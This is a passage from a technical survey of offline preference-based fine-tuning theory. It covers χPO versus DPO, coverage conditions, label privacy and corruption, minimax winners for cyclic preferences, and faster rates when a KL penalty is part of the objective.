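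A large $\beta$ increases the second term and a small one increases the third. The best choice is proportional to $1/\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi^{\dagger})\,n}$, which makes the bound scale like $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi^{\dagger})/n}$. But the developer usually doesn't know the coverage of the best comparator. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ doesn't require knowing it, but the bound then scales like $C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi^{\dagger})/\sqrt n$. For the policy that returns the best of 16 answers, this choice requires about eight times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Huang and colleagues show that some single $\beta$ achieves the better rate against all comparators, but they don't know how to find it from data.

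The constants in the paper's explicit bound are large. Even with only two candidate policies and the best $\beta$, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after nearly 10 million comparisons when $R=1$, $V=2$, $\delta=0.05$ and the comparator has a coefficient of 2.

### An example in which no β makes DPO competitive

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on the two-context, four-response problem they used against the supervised term. The table shows the suboptimality relative to always giving $a_0$, for the case where a log of 10,000 comparisons leaves the learner with the wrong reward function, which overrates the rare response $a_2$ in the second context.

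| $\beta$ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.178 | 0.0079 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.0025 |
| 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.0013 |
| 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.0062 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward function. At $\beta=0.05$, DPO gives $a_2$ 69% of the time in the second context, while χPO gives it 0.05% of the time. χPO can therefore use a much smaller $\beta$, which is necessary in the first context because $a_0$ is better than the other responses by only 0.038. DPO's best result over all values of $\beta$ is about 0.013, ten times χPO's best. With 100 million comparisons, the best results are about 0.004 for DPO and less than a millionth for χPO.

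The first context is essential to this comparison because DPO fails for every $\beta$ only when the same $\beta$ must also separate responses with nearly equal rewards. The paper's main text discusses only the second context, where DPO does badly for $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$. But with $\beta=1/\log n$, DPO's loss there is only about $1/\sqrt n$, the rate guaranteed for χPO.

### Summarization experiments

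Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts. The reference policy was Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model already trained to imitate summaries, and the log contained about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o compared each method's summaries of 512 posts with those in the imitation dataset. The table gives average win rates over three training runs, with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the log | χPO | DPO |
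|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At the standard setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, DPO and χPO are practically tied. χPO degrades less than DPO with longer training and a weaker penalty. In the two-pass runs, DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass and then fell, while χPO's kept rising before levelling off. χPO still lost more than 8 percentage points between one and four passes at $\beta=0.05$, so it reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it.

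Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ gives χPO an advantage because its penalty is stronger for the same weight, and χPO also had more tuning. Large density ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced the link with $z^a+\gamma\log z$, limited the exponent $a\log z$ to between −88 and 20, and searched over two values each of $a$ and $\gamma$. The paper's list of settings implies that five of the six χPO results use $a=1/4$ and one uses the linear term from the theorem. Huang and colleagues state that a smaller $a$ still gives a single-policy guarantee with a slower rate, but they don't write out the proof. The experiments are therefore better evidence for penalties stronger than KL in general than for the chi-squared penalty in particular.

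### Logs from other models

The theory also requires the reference policy to have produced the log. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tested χPO on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the log and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. The table gives win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, with each method stopped at its best point.

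| Initial model | χPO | DPO with supervised term | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 70.7% | 69.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 82.8% | 72.4% | 87.2% |

PEPO was clearly ahead on both models, with standard errors of at most 1.6 points. χPO did as well as the supervised term on Llama and much better on Mistral, even though its guarantee does not apply to this log.

Barla and colleagues also constructed an example in which the mismatch makes χPO fail. One of three responses has a mean reward of 1.5 and the others have 1. The best response makes up 93% of the log, so its reward is easy to estimate, but the reference policy gives it only 0.025% of the time. With $\beta=0.001$, the chi-squared penalty for always giving this response is about 2, four times the gain in reward. Even with the exact rewards, χPO would give the best response only about 12% of the time. The penalty depends on how rare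 a response is under the reference policy, and that rarity measures uncertainty about the reward only if the log has the same distribution as the policy.

PEPO does not require knowing where the log came from, but its proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the number of each. No DPO-like method yet has a single-policy guarantee that covers both general policy classes and logs of unknown origin.

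### Limits of the guarantee

If every policy in the class has implicit reward gaps of at most $V$, none has a density ratio much above $V/\beta$. Assuming this limit is less circular than it looks, because the optimal policy under the combined penalty satisfies such a limit, and the learner could in principle discard policies that don't. But checking every pair of responses is impractical for a language model, and its density ratios on long texts can be enormous.

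Huang and colleagues also analyse a version that avoids $V$. It fits a reward model with bounded scores and then uses reinforcement learning with the penalty

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The small number $\eta$ caps the fraction at $1/\eta$. This version needs a second training step and a set of unlabelled prompts, but prompts are much cheaper to collect than comparisons.

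Because of the factor $e^{2R}$, raising the reward range $R$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons needed by about 9 million, even if $V$ stays the same. Huang and colleagues call exponential dependence on $R$ intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Some of it is unavoidable when the logged pairs are one-sided, but the exponent in their bound is twice that in the bound for FREEHAND, the pessimistic algorithm for general reward classes.

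$C_{\mathrm{av}}$ depends only on probabilities, not on which reward functions are plausible. It is therefore infinite whenever the comparator gives responses that the log could never contain, even if their value could be inferred from their features. The coefficient of Zhan and colleagues can be finite in such cases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier methods have guarantees with tighter coefficients, which their own proof apparently cannot achieve.

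This matters for language models because $C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi)$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. The DPO policies that Song and colleagues trained for summarization had KL divergences of 45 to 69 from the reference, so their coefficients were above $10^{19}$. If a much better policy lies that far from the reference, the theorem gives no useful guarantee of matching it, though a method with a tighter coefficient might give one.

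### Private and corrupted labels

The combined penalty has since appeared in other methods. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses it for logs that also contain numerical ratings. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the penalty but changes the loss to handle labels with deliberate noise or errors. It replaces the negative log-likelihood with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. This squared error is never more than 1, whereas one wrong label can make the negative log-likelihood very large when rewards are unbounded.

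To protect raters' privacy, a developer can randomly flip some labels before storing them. With privacy parameter $\tau$, each label stays correct with probability $e^\tau/(1+e^\tau)$, which is 73% for $\tau=1$. The learner rescales the stored labels by $c=(e^\tau+1)/(e^\tau-1)$ to remove the resulting bias. If a fraction $q$ of labels had already come from an arbitrary source before the flipping, the suboptimality is at most of order

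$$\frac{Ve^{2R}}{R}\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi^{\dagger})}\left(c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt q\right).$$

For $\tau=1$, $c$ is about 2.2, so privacy requires nearly five times as many comparisons, and the stricter $\tau=0.1$ requires 400 times as many. More data does not reduce the error from corruption, so with $q=0.01$ the second term in the brackets stays at 0.1. Zhou and colleagues believe a better proof would replace $\sqrt q$ with $q$.

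If the corruption happens after the flipping, $\sqrt q$ becomes $\sqrt{cq}$, because the rescaling also magnifies the corrupted labels. For $\tau=0.1$, the corruption term is about 4.5 times as large. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the order matters. However, tight results for the simpler problem of estimating an average show a similar difference.

Zhou and colleagues also consider a trusted developer who sees the raw log but must not let the trained policy reveal any individual record, including its prompt and responses. Their algorithm picks a policy at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the squared error rises. The factor $c$ then becomes $1+1/\sqrt\tau$, or about 4.2 instead of 20 for $\tau=0.1$. However, nobody has an efficient way to sample from this distribution for a large policy class, so the result shows what can be learned from the log but doesn't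 provide a practical training method.

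## Preferences that no reward function explains (2022 to 2026)

The guarantee for χPO, like the earlier ones, assumes that a hidden reward drives people's choices. But a group can have preferences that no reward explains, even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a cautious one third. Another third rank them detailed, cautious, short, and the rest rank them cautious, short, detailed. Then two thirds of raters prefer short to detailed, two thirds detailed to cautious, and two thirds cautious to short. Any ranking of the three answers contradicts at least one of these majorities.

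If the log contains all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts an even split for every pair. If the log has no comparisons of the cautious answer with the short one, the fit gives the short answer a reward 1.39 higher and predicts that it beats the cautious one 80% of the time, when it actually wins 33%. Pessimism does not prevent this mistake, because more data only narrows the confidence set around the wrong reward difference.

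It is unclear how much this matters for language models. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite evidence of cycles in human decisions. They also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores each response separately, and a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner, on the same comparisons. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, the preference model scored 80.7% and the reward model 74.2% when both started from a small Gemma model. With a larger Llama model, the scores were 94.8% and 87.8%. In the other categories they differed by less than 2 points. This is weak evidence of cycles, since problems in mathematics and coding usually have correct answers, and comparing two responses directly may make errors easier to detect.

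### A policy that no other beats

Without rewards, the learner can still estimate the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a rater prefers one response to another. The *win margin* is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

$$\ell(x,y,y')=2P(y\succ y'\mid x)-1 .$$

Swapping the two responses reverses its sign. Let $\ell(\pi,\pi')$ be the average margin when one response comes from $\pi$ and the other from $\pi'$. The new target is the *minimax winner*, or von Neumann winner:

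$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\ell(\pi,\pi').$$

A minimax winner is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and try to produce the response that raters prefer. Because the game is symmetric, by the minimax theorem some policy has a worst-case margin of zero, so no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the example with three answers, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Always giving the same answer would lose to one of the others two thirds of the time. If a reward function explains the preferences, always giving the response with the highest reward is a minimax winner.

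The *duality gap* replaces suboptimality as the measure of error:

$$\mathrm{DG}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ell(\pi',\pi)-\min_{\pi'}\ell(\pi,\pi')=2\max_{\pi'}\ell(\pi',\pi).$$

If the strongest challenger beats $\pi$ a fraction $w$ of the time, the gap is $4w-2$. The policy that always gives the short answer has a gap of $2/3$. A gap of 0.04 means no challenger wins more than 51% of the time.

### The log must cover the challengers

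To find out whether a policy is unbeaten, the learner needs information about its possible opponents as well as about the policy itself. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, showed what this requires of the log, using two games in which one player tries to maximize a payoff and the other to minimize it:

| Maximizer's action | Payoff against $b_1$ | Payoff against $b_2$ |
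|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ in game 1 and $(a_2,b_2)$ in game 2. A log with every pair except $(a_2,b_1)$ covers both equilibria, but the learner can't use it to tell the games apart. Whatever strategies the learner chooses, the duality gap is at least 0.25 in at least one of the games.

*Unilateral coverage* requires the log to cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the other player. The log in the example misses only one of these combinations, so Cui and Du conclude that no weaker condition is enough in general. They also give a pessimistic algorithm whose gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ under unilateral coverage.

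For preferences, the log must therefore include comparisons between the minimax winner's responses and every response a challenger might give, but it need not include comparisons between challengers. If a single response out of 100 is unbeaten, the log needs only the 99 pairs that include it, not all 4,950. A developer who doesn't yet know the best response can't plan such a log. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, unilateral coverage requires that policy to produce every possible challenger's responses often enough, which amounts to all-policy coverage.

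### Why single-policy coverage fails for preferences

Cui and Du's games are not preference problems, because their payoffs do not reverse sign when the players swap actions. Huang and colleagues constructed an example that does have this symmetry. It has one context and four responses. Responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ tie with each other, and their results against $d$ depend on which of two cases is true:

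| Response | Wins against $d$, case 1 | Wins against $d$, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 50% | 0% |
| $b$ | 0% | 50% |
| $c$ | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the reference policy gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ equally often and never gives $d$. Always giving $a$ is a minimax winner in case 1, and always giving $b$ is one in case 2. Both policies have a density ratio of only 3, so single-policy coverage holds. (The theorem's ratio is 2, which corresponds to leaving $c$ out of the log.) But in both cases, either response is equally likely to win each logged comparison, so the log contains no information about which case is true.

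For any policy $\pi$, the duality gaps are

$$\mathrm{DG}_1=2\max\{\pi(b)-\pi(c),\,\pi(d),\,0\},\qquad \mathrm{DG}_2=2\big(\pi(a)+\pi(c)\big).$$

The first gap is at least $\pi(b)-\pi(c)+\pi(d)$, so the two gaps add up to at least $1+\pi(a)$. Every learner therefore has an expected gap of at least $1/2$ in one of the cases, no matter how large the log is. At a gap of $1/2$, the strongest challenger wins 62.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues' Theorem 7.1 states a smaller bound of $1/8$.

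A reward function would rule this example out. If $a$ tied with both $b$ and $d$, all three would have the same reward, so $b$ would also tie with $d$. Without a reward function, $b$ can tie with every action it was compared with in the log and still lose to $d$ every time.

### Pessimism about the preference function

Ye and colleagues developed a pessimistic algorithm for this setting, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ on both players:

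$$J_P(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The learner fits a preference function $\hat P$ by maximum likelihood in a finite class $\mathcal P$ that contains the true function. It keeps every function in the class whose squared differences from $\hat P$ on the logged pairs add up to at most $\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)$. It then picks the policy with the best worst case over opponents and the preference functions it kept.

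The proof shows where the need for unilateral coverage comes from. Let $\pi^*$ now be the equilibrium policy of the penalized game, and let $\tilde\pi$ and $\tilde P$ be its worst opponent and preference function. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case, so its own worst-case value is at least $J_{\tilde P}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)$. If the set contains the true function $P^*$, the learned policy really achieves at least that much against any opponent. Meanwhile, the equilibrium value is at most $J_{P^*}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)$. The learned policy therefore falls short of the equilibrium value by at most

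$$J_{P^*}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)-J_{\tilde P}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi).$$

This is an estimation error for $\pi^*$ against a single opponent. Since nobody knows in advance which opponent that will be, the log has to cover $\pi^*$ against all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio, over opponents and preference functions, of the squared error for $\pi^*$ against an opponent to the mean squared error on logged pairs. Unlike the bounds for Bradley–Terry, this one has no factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. It measures success in win rates, so the learner never has to convert them into rewards.

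Ye and colleagues doubt that $C$ is small for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the answers of two Gemma models with about 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, which implies enormous density ratios. $C$ could still be moderate if the preference function generalizes well from one response to another. But they concluded that a fixed log probably isn't enough to learn the optimal policy, and their experiments tested a method that collects new comparisons instead. That method won 17.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while two offline methods won about 9.3% each. Neither offline method used the pessimistic algorithm, so the results are no evidence of how well that algorithm works.

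### Self-play with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues' *iterative χPO* avoids searching over a confidence set. It first estimates the win margin by least squares, then improves the policy through self-play. In each round, a response's reward is its estimated margin against the current policy. The learner updates the policy to increase this reward, subject to χPO's combined chi-squared and KL penalty and a second penalty for moving far from the current policy. Each update is a regression on unlabelled pairs from the reference policy. The output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

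With $n$ labelled comparisons and $m$ unlabelled pairs, the guarantee is, up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\min_{C\ge1}\big\{s(\hat\pi,C)+C\,(\varepsilon_n+\varepsilon_m)\big\}.$$

The error from the labelled comparisons, $\varepsilon_n$, is $\log(|\mathcal L||\Pi|/\delta)$ divided by $\sqrt n$. The error from the unlabelled pairs, $\varepsilon_m$, is $V\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ divided by $\sqrt m$. $\Pi$ and $\mathcal L$ are the classes of policies and win-margin functions, and $V$ bounds the implicit rewards. The term $s(\hat\pi,C)$ is the strongest challenger's margin over the learned policy minus the margin of the strongest challenger whose chi-squared divergence from the reference is at most $C$ in every context.

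The log therefore only needs to cover, for any policy the learner might output, some challenger that does nearly as well against it as the strongest one. Huang and colleagues call this a local coverage condition and show that it is weaker than unilateral coverage. The condition fails in their four-response example. If the learner always gives $b$ in case 1, $d$ beats it every time while every covered challenger only ties, so $s(\hat\pi,C)=1$ for every $C$. A developer can't check the condition from the log, because $s$ depends on how people would judge responses that the log may not contain.

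### Fast rates without pessimism

In April 2026, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, showed that a learner can do without lower bounds if the KL penalty is part of the goal. Their algorithm estimates the payoffs by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the estimated game as if it were the true one. Under unilateral coverage with coefficient $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$, the duality gap of the penalized game is at most of order

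$$\Big(\frac1\beta+\frac1{\beta^3}\Big)\frac{C_{\mathrm{uni}}\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the class of payoff functions. The gap shrinks like $1/n$, whereas Ye and colleagues' bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

The argument is short for preferences, where both players have the same equilibrium policy. Take one context, and let $G$ and $\hat G$ be the matrices of true and estimated win margins. The two equilibria satisfy

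$$\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{G\pi^*/\beta},\qquad \hat\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat G\hat\pi/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by the difference $v=\hat\pi-\pi^*$ gives

$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big]=v^{\top}\hat Gv+v^{\top}(\hat G-G)\pi^*=v^{\top}(\hat G-G)\pi^* .$$

The term $v^{\top}\hat Gv$ is zero because swapping two responses reverses the sign of their margin. This removes any error that depends on how two challengers compare. Let $E$ be the largest error in any response's estimated margin against $\pi^*$. The left side is at least $\beta\|v\|_1^2$ by Pinsker's inequality, and the right side is at most $\|v\|_1E$, so $\|v\|_1\le E/\beta$.

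The most a challenger can gain against $\hat\pi$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\hat\pi$ from the best response to it. That divergence is at most half the squared difference between the exponents of the two policies, so the gain is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big(1+\frac2\beta\Big)^2E^2 .$$

Because the error enters as a square, and $E^2$ shrinks like $C_{\mathrm{uni}}/n$ on average over contexts, the rate is $1/n$.

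Finding the equilibrium exactly may take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play on the estimated game. In each round, each player shifts probability toward responses that do well against the other's current policy, and is also pulled back toward the reference policy. After $T$ rounds this adds an error of order $1/(\beta\sqrt T)$, which more rounds can reduce without new labels.

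### How this fits with the impossibility results

The theorem shows that pessimism is unnecessary for the penalized goal. It doesn't contradict Cui and Du, because it still assumes unilateral coverage, which gives the learner information about challengers.

The penalized goal is also easier. In the four-response example, it excludes $d$ because the reference never gives that response. Suppose instead that the reference gives $d$ one time in a million, and the learner always gives $b$ in case 1. The best challenger's margin minus its KL penalty is then 0.86 at $\beta=0.01$, but only about 0.002 at $\beta=0.1$. A policy can therefore be close to the penalized equilibrium and still lose almost every time to a response that the reference rarely gives.

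Reducing $\beta$ brings the goal closer to the plain win rate but weakens the guarantee. If $\beta$ must shrink in proportion to the desired gap $\epsilon$, this guarantee requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ comparisons. The pessimistic bound does not explicitly depend on $\beta$ and requires only about $1/\epsilon^2$. The faster rate is therefore useful mainly to a developer who wants a substantial KL penalty for its own sake.

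Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantee as, to their knowledge, the first without pessimism for these games. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* had already proved a guarantee without pessimism for preferences in 2025, also with a rate of $1/n$. It requires the log to cover only the reference policy, which is automatic if that policy generated the responses. Unilateral coverage, which is necessary in games without a penalty, is not a separate requirement here because the penalized equilibrium never raises or lowers a response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. But the number of comparisons needed contains a factor of order $e^{8/\beta}/\beta^3$. At $\beta=0.1$, the theorem's constant exceeds $10^{39}$, while $1/\beta+1/\beta^3$ in the 2026 bound is about 1,000. The 2026 bound is far better when $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ is moderate, but $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ can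 be enormous if challengers can use responses that the log rarely contains.

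## Faster rates when the KL penalty is part of the goal (2024 to 2026)

Zhang and colleagues' faster rate for preference games comes from counting the KL penalty as part of the goal. The same change speeds up learning when a reward function does explain people's preferences. Let $J_\beta(\pi)$ be the expected true reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, and let $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r^*/\beta}$ be the policy that maximizes it. Instead of lost reward, the papers in this line of work measure the *penalized suboptimality*

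$$\Delta_\beta(\hat\pi)=J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A policy can score zero here and still earn less than the policy with the highest reward, because $\pi^*$ gives up some reward to stay near the reference. The papers write $\eta=1/\beta$ for the inverse penalty strength, so a penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$ means $\eta=10$. They assume rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards span a range $R$ instead, $\eta R$ replaces $\eta$.

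### Why the loss is quadratic in the error

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and one is better by $\delta$, but the learner estimates that they are equal. Its policy is then a coin flip. In terms of reward alone, this costs $\delta/2$. The penalized suboptimality is

$$\beta\log\cosh\frac{\delta}{2\beta}\approx\frac{\eta\,\delta^2}{8}\quad\text{for }\delta\text{ well below }\beta .$$

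The optimal policy would also have been close to a coin flip, so the learner loses little. For $\beta=0.1$, the loss is 0.0005 for an error of 0.02 and 0.002 for an error of 0.04.

With $n$ comparisons of two nearly equal responses, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $2/\sqrt n$. An error of that size lowers the reward by about $1/\sqrt n$ but the penalized goal by only $\eta/(2n)$. Reducing the loss to $\varepsilon=0.01$ therefore takes about 10,000 comparisons for reward alone and about 500 for the penalized goal with $\beta=0.1$ ($\eta=1/\beta=10$). In general, the data needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ for reward alone and $\eta/\varepsilon$ for the penalized goal.

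The same holds for any number of responses. The best penalized value for a reward function $g$ is $\beta\log Z_g$. Its slope with respect to the reward of a response is that response's probability under $\pi_g$, the optimal policy for $g$, and its curvature is a variance. Taylor's theorem then gives

$$\Delta_\beta(\pi_g)=\frac\eta2\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\gamma}\big[g(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big],$$

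where $\pi_\gamma$ is the optimal policy for some mixture $\gamma g+(1-\gamma)r^*$ of the estimated and true rewards. The variance ignores any constant added to all rewards in a context, so the formula suits comparison data.

### From all-policy to single-policy coverage

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a slightly weaker form of this formula in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Their greedy learner maximizes the penalized goal under the maximum likelihood estimate. The error has to be small under $\pi_\gamma$, which lies somewhere between the optimal policy and the learned one, so they assumed that the log covers every response.

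Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, replaced this with single-policy coverage by using pessimism. For comparisons, coverage of a response depends on how far two candidate rewards can disagree about it when they nearly agree on the log. With $f=g-h$ for two rewards in the class $\mathcal R$,

$$D^2(x,y)=\sup_{g,h\in\mathcal R}\frac{\big(f(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(x,y')]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{x'}\mathrm{Var}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(x',y')]} .$$

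(The paper's definition subtracts whatever constant fits best for each response separately, which would make $D^2$ zero. Subtracting the average under the reference policy is what the proof needs.)

Let $D^2_{\max}$ be the largest value and $D^2_{\pi^*}$ the average over the optimal policy's responses. If the reference generated both responses in every pair, the number of comparisons needed is, up to constants and logarithms:

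| Method | Comparisons for penalized suboptimality $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Greedy (2024) | $\eta\,D^2_{\max}\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon$ |
| Pessimistic (2025) | $\eta\,D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon$ |

Here $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class. In the South African example, suppose the reference policy gives the long answer 50% of the time, the bare name 49% and "Jacob Zuma" 1%, and the rewards are halved to 1, 0.5 and 0. With a separate reward for each response, $D^2$ is about 1 for each of the first two answers and 99 for "Jacob Zuma". At $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy almost never gives "Jacob Zuma", so $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is about 1, while $D^2_{\max}$ is 99.

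Xiong and colleagues had already combined pessimism with a KL penalty, but their bound leads to a $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the standard argument for pessimism, which cancels the KL terms and so does not use the curvature.

### How pessimism enters the proof

The pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty proportional to $D(x,y)$ from each estimated reward. With high probability, its error $e=g-r^*$ is then never positive, once rewards are measured relative to a suitable constant for each context. The proof bounds the loss by $\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^2]$ and asks how this changes as $\gamma$ moves from 0, where $\pi_\gamma=\pi^*$, to 1, where $\pi_\gamma$ is the learned policy. The derivative is

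$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^2]=\eta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^3]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^2]\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e]\Big]=-\eta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(|e|,e^2\big)\le0 .$$

The second equality holds only because $e$ is never positive. Underrating a response moves probability away from it, so the largest errors get less weight as $\gamma$ grows. The average squared error is therefore largest at $\gamma=0$, and coverage of $\pi^*$ is enough. The error is at most twice the penalty, which gives the bound in the table.

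For example, suppose the optimal policy gives some response 1% of the time and $\beta=0.1$. If the learner overestimates the response's reward by 0.5, it gives the response 60% of the time and has a penalized suboptimality of 0.21. If it underestimates the reward by 0.5, it almost never gives the response, and its penalized suboptimality is only 0.001.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for comparisons. Their hard problems have two responses per context, and the reference gives one of them with probability $1/C$. Its reward is higher by just enough for the optimal policy to use both about equally, apart from a small difference of unknown sign. Any learner then needs at least on the order of

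$$C\log\mathcal N\cdot\min\Big\{\frac\eta\varepsilon,\ \frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}$$

comparisons. (The theorem has $C^2$ in the second case, but the construction supports $C$.) The upper and lower bounds agree on $\eta/\varepsilon$ but not quite on coverage, because $C$ is a density ratio and $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is not. Either can be much larger than the other. The theorem for the pessimistic learner claims a bound with the smaller of the two, but its proof establishes only the one with $D^2_{\pi^*}$.

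### Penalties that need neither pessimism nor coverage

The guarantee does not depend on coverage if the penalty is $\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$ for a *strongly convex* $f$, meaning that its second derivative is at least some $\alpha>0$ everywhere. The chi-squared penalty has $\alpha=1$. The KL penalty uses $f(z)=z\log z$, which is not strongly convex because its second derivative, $1/z$, approaches zero as the density ratio $z$ grows.

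Under a KL penalty, the effect of a reward error depends on the response's probability under the learned policy, which may be large. Under a strongly convex penalty, it depends on the probability under the reference. For a greedy learner with estimated reward $\hat r$, the curvature argument gives

$$\Delta(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\eta}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big].$$

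If both logged responses are drawn from the reference policy, this variance is half the mean squared error in the logged reward gaps, which maximum likelihood controls directly. The number of comparisons needed is of order $\eta\log\mathcal N/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, and Zhao and colleagues prove a matching lower bound.

Their experiments, which use numerical rewards, are consistent with this. In one simulation with 100 responses and 20 features, they mixed a uniform reference policy with one that favours the worst responses. Poorer coverage consistently raised the loss under the KL penalty, but made little difference under the chi-squared penalty once the log was large. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the gap under the KL penalty also shrank as the log grew.

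### The case for greedy learning

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* challenged the need for pessimism under the KL penalty itself. As in its result for general preferences, the argument uses the limit of $e^\eta$ on how much an optimal policy can change a response's probability. The intermediate policy $\pi_\gamma$ obeys the same limit, so the error under $\pi_\gamma$ is at most $e^\eta$ times the error under the reference. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* states that

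$$n\ \ge\ \frac{6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C_{\mathrm{ref}}\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons are enough, where $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 1 if the reference generated the log. The proof changes the distribution of only one response in each pair, so $e^{\eta}$ would do in place of $e^{2\eta}$. (It also leaves a constant unsquared, which makes the bound nearly four times too small.)

The learner no longer needs confidence bounds, but its guarantee now includes the exponential factor. The table compares the bounds for $\varepsilon=0.01$, leaving out coverage, class size and constants. For reward alone, the rate $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000.

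| $\beta$ | Pessimistic | Greedy, with $e^{\eta}$ | Greedy, with $e^{2\eta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 270 | 740 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1,500 | 11,000 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 74,000 | 11 million |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 22 million | 490 billion |

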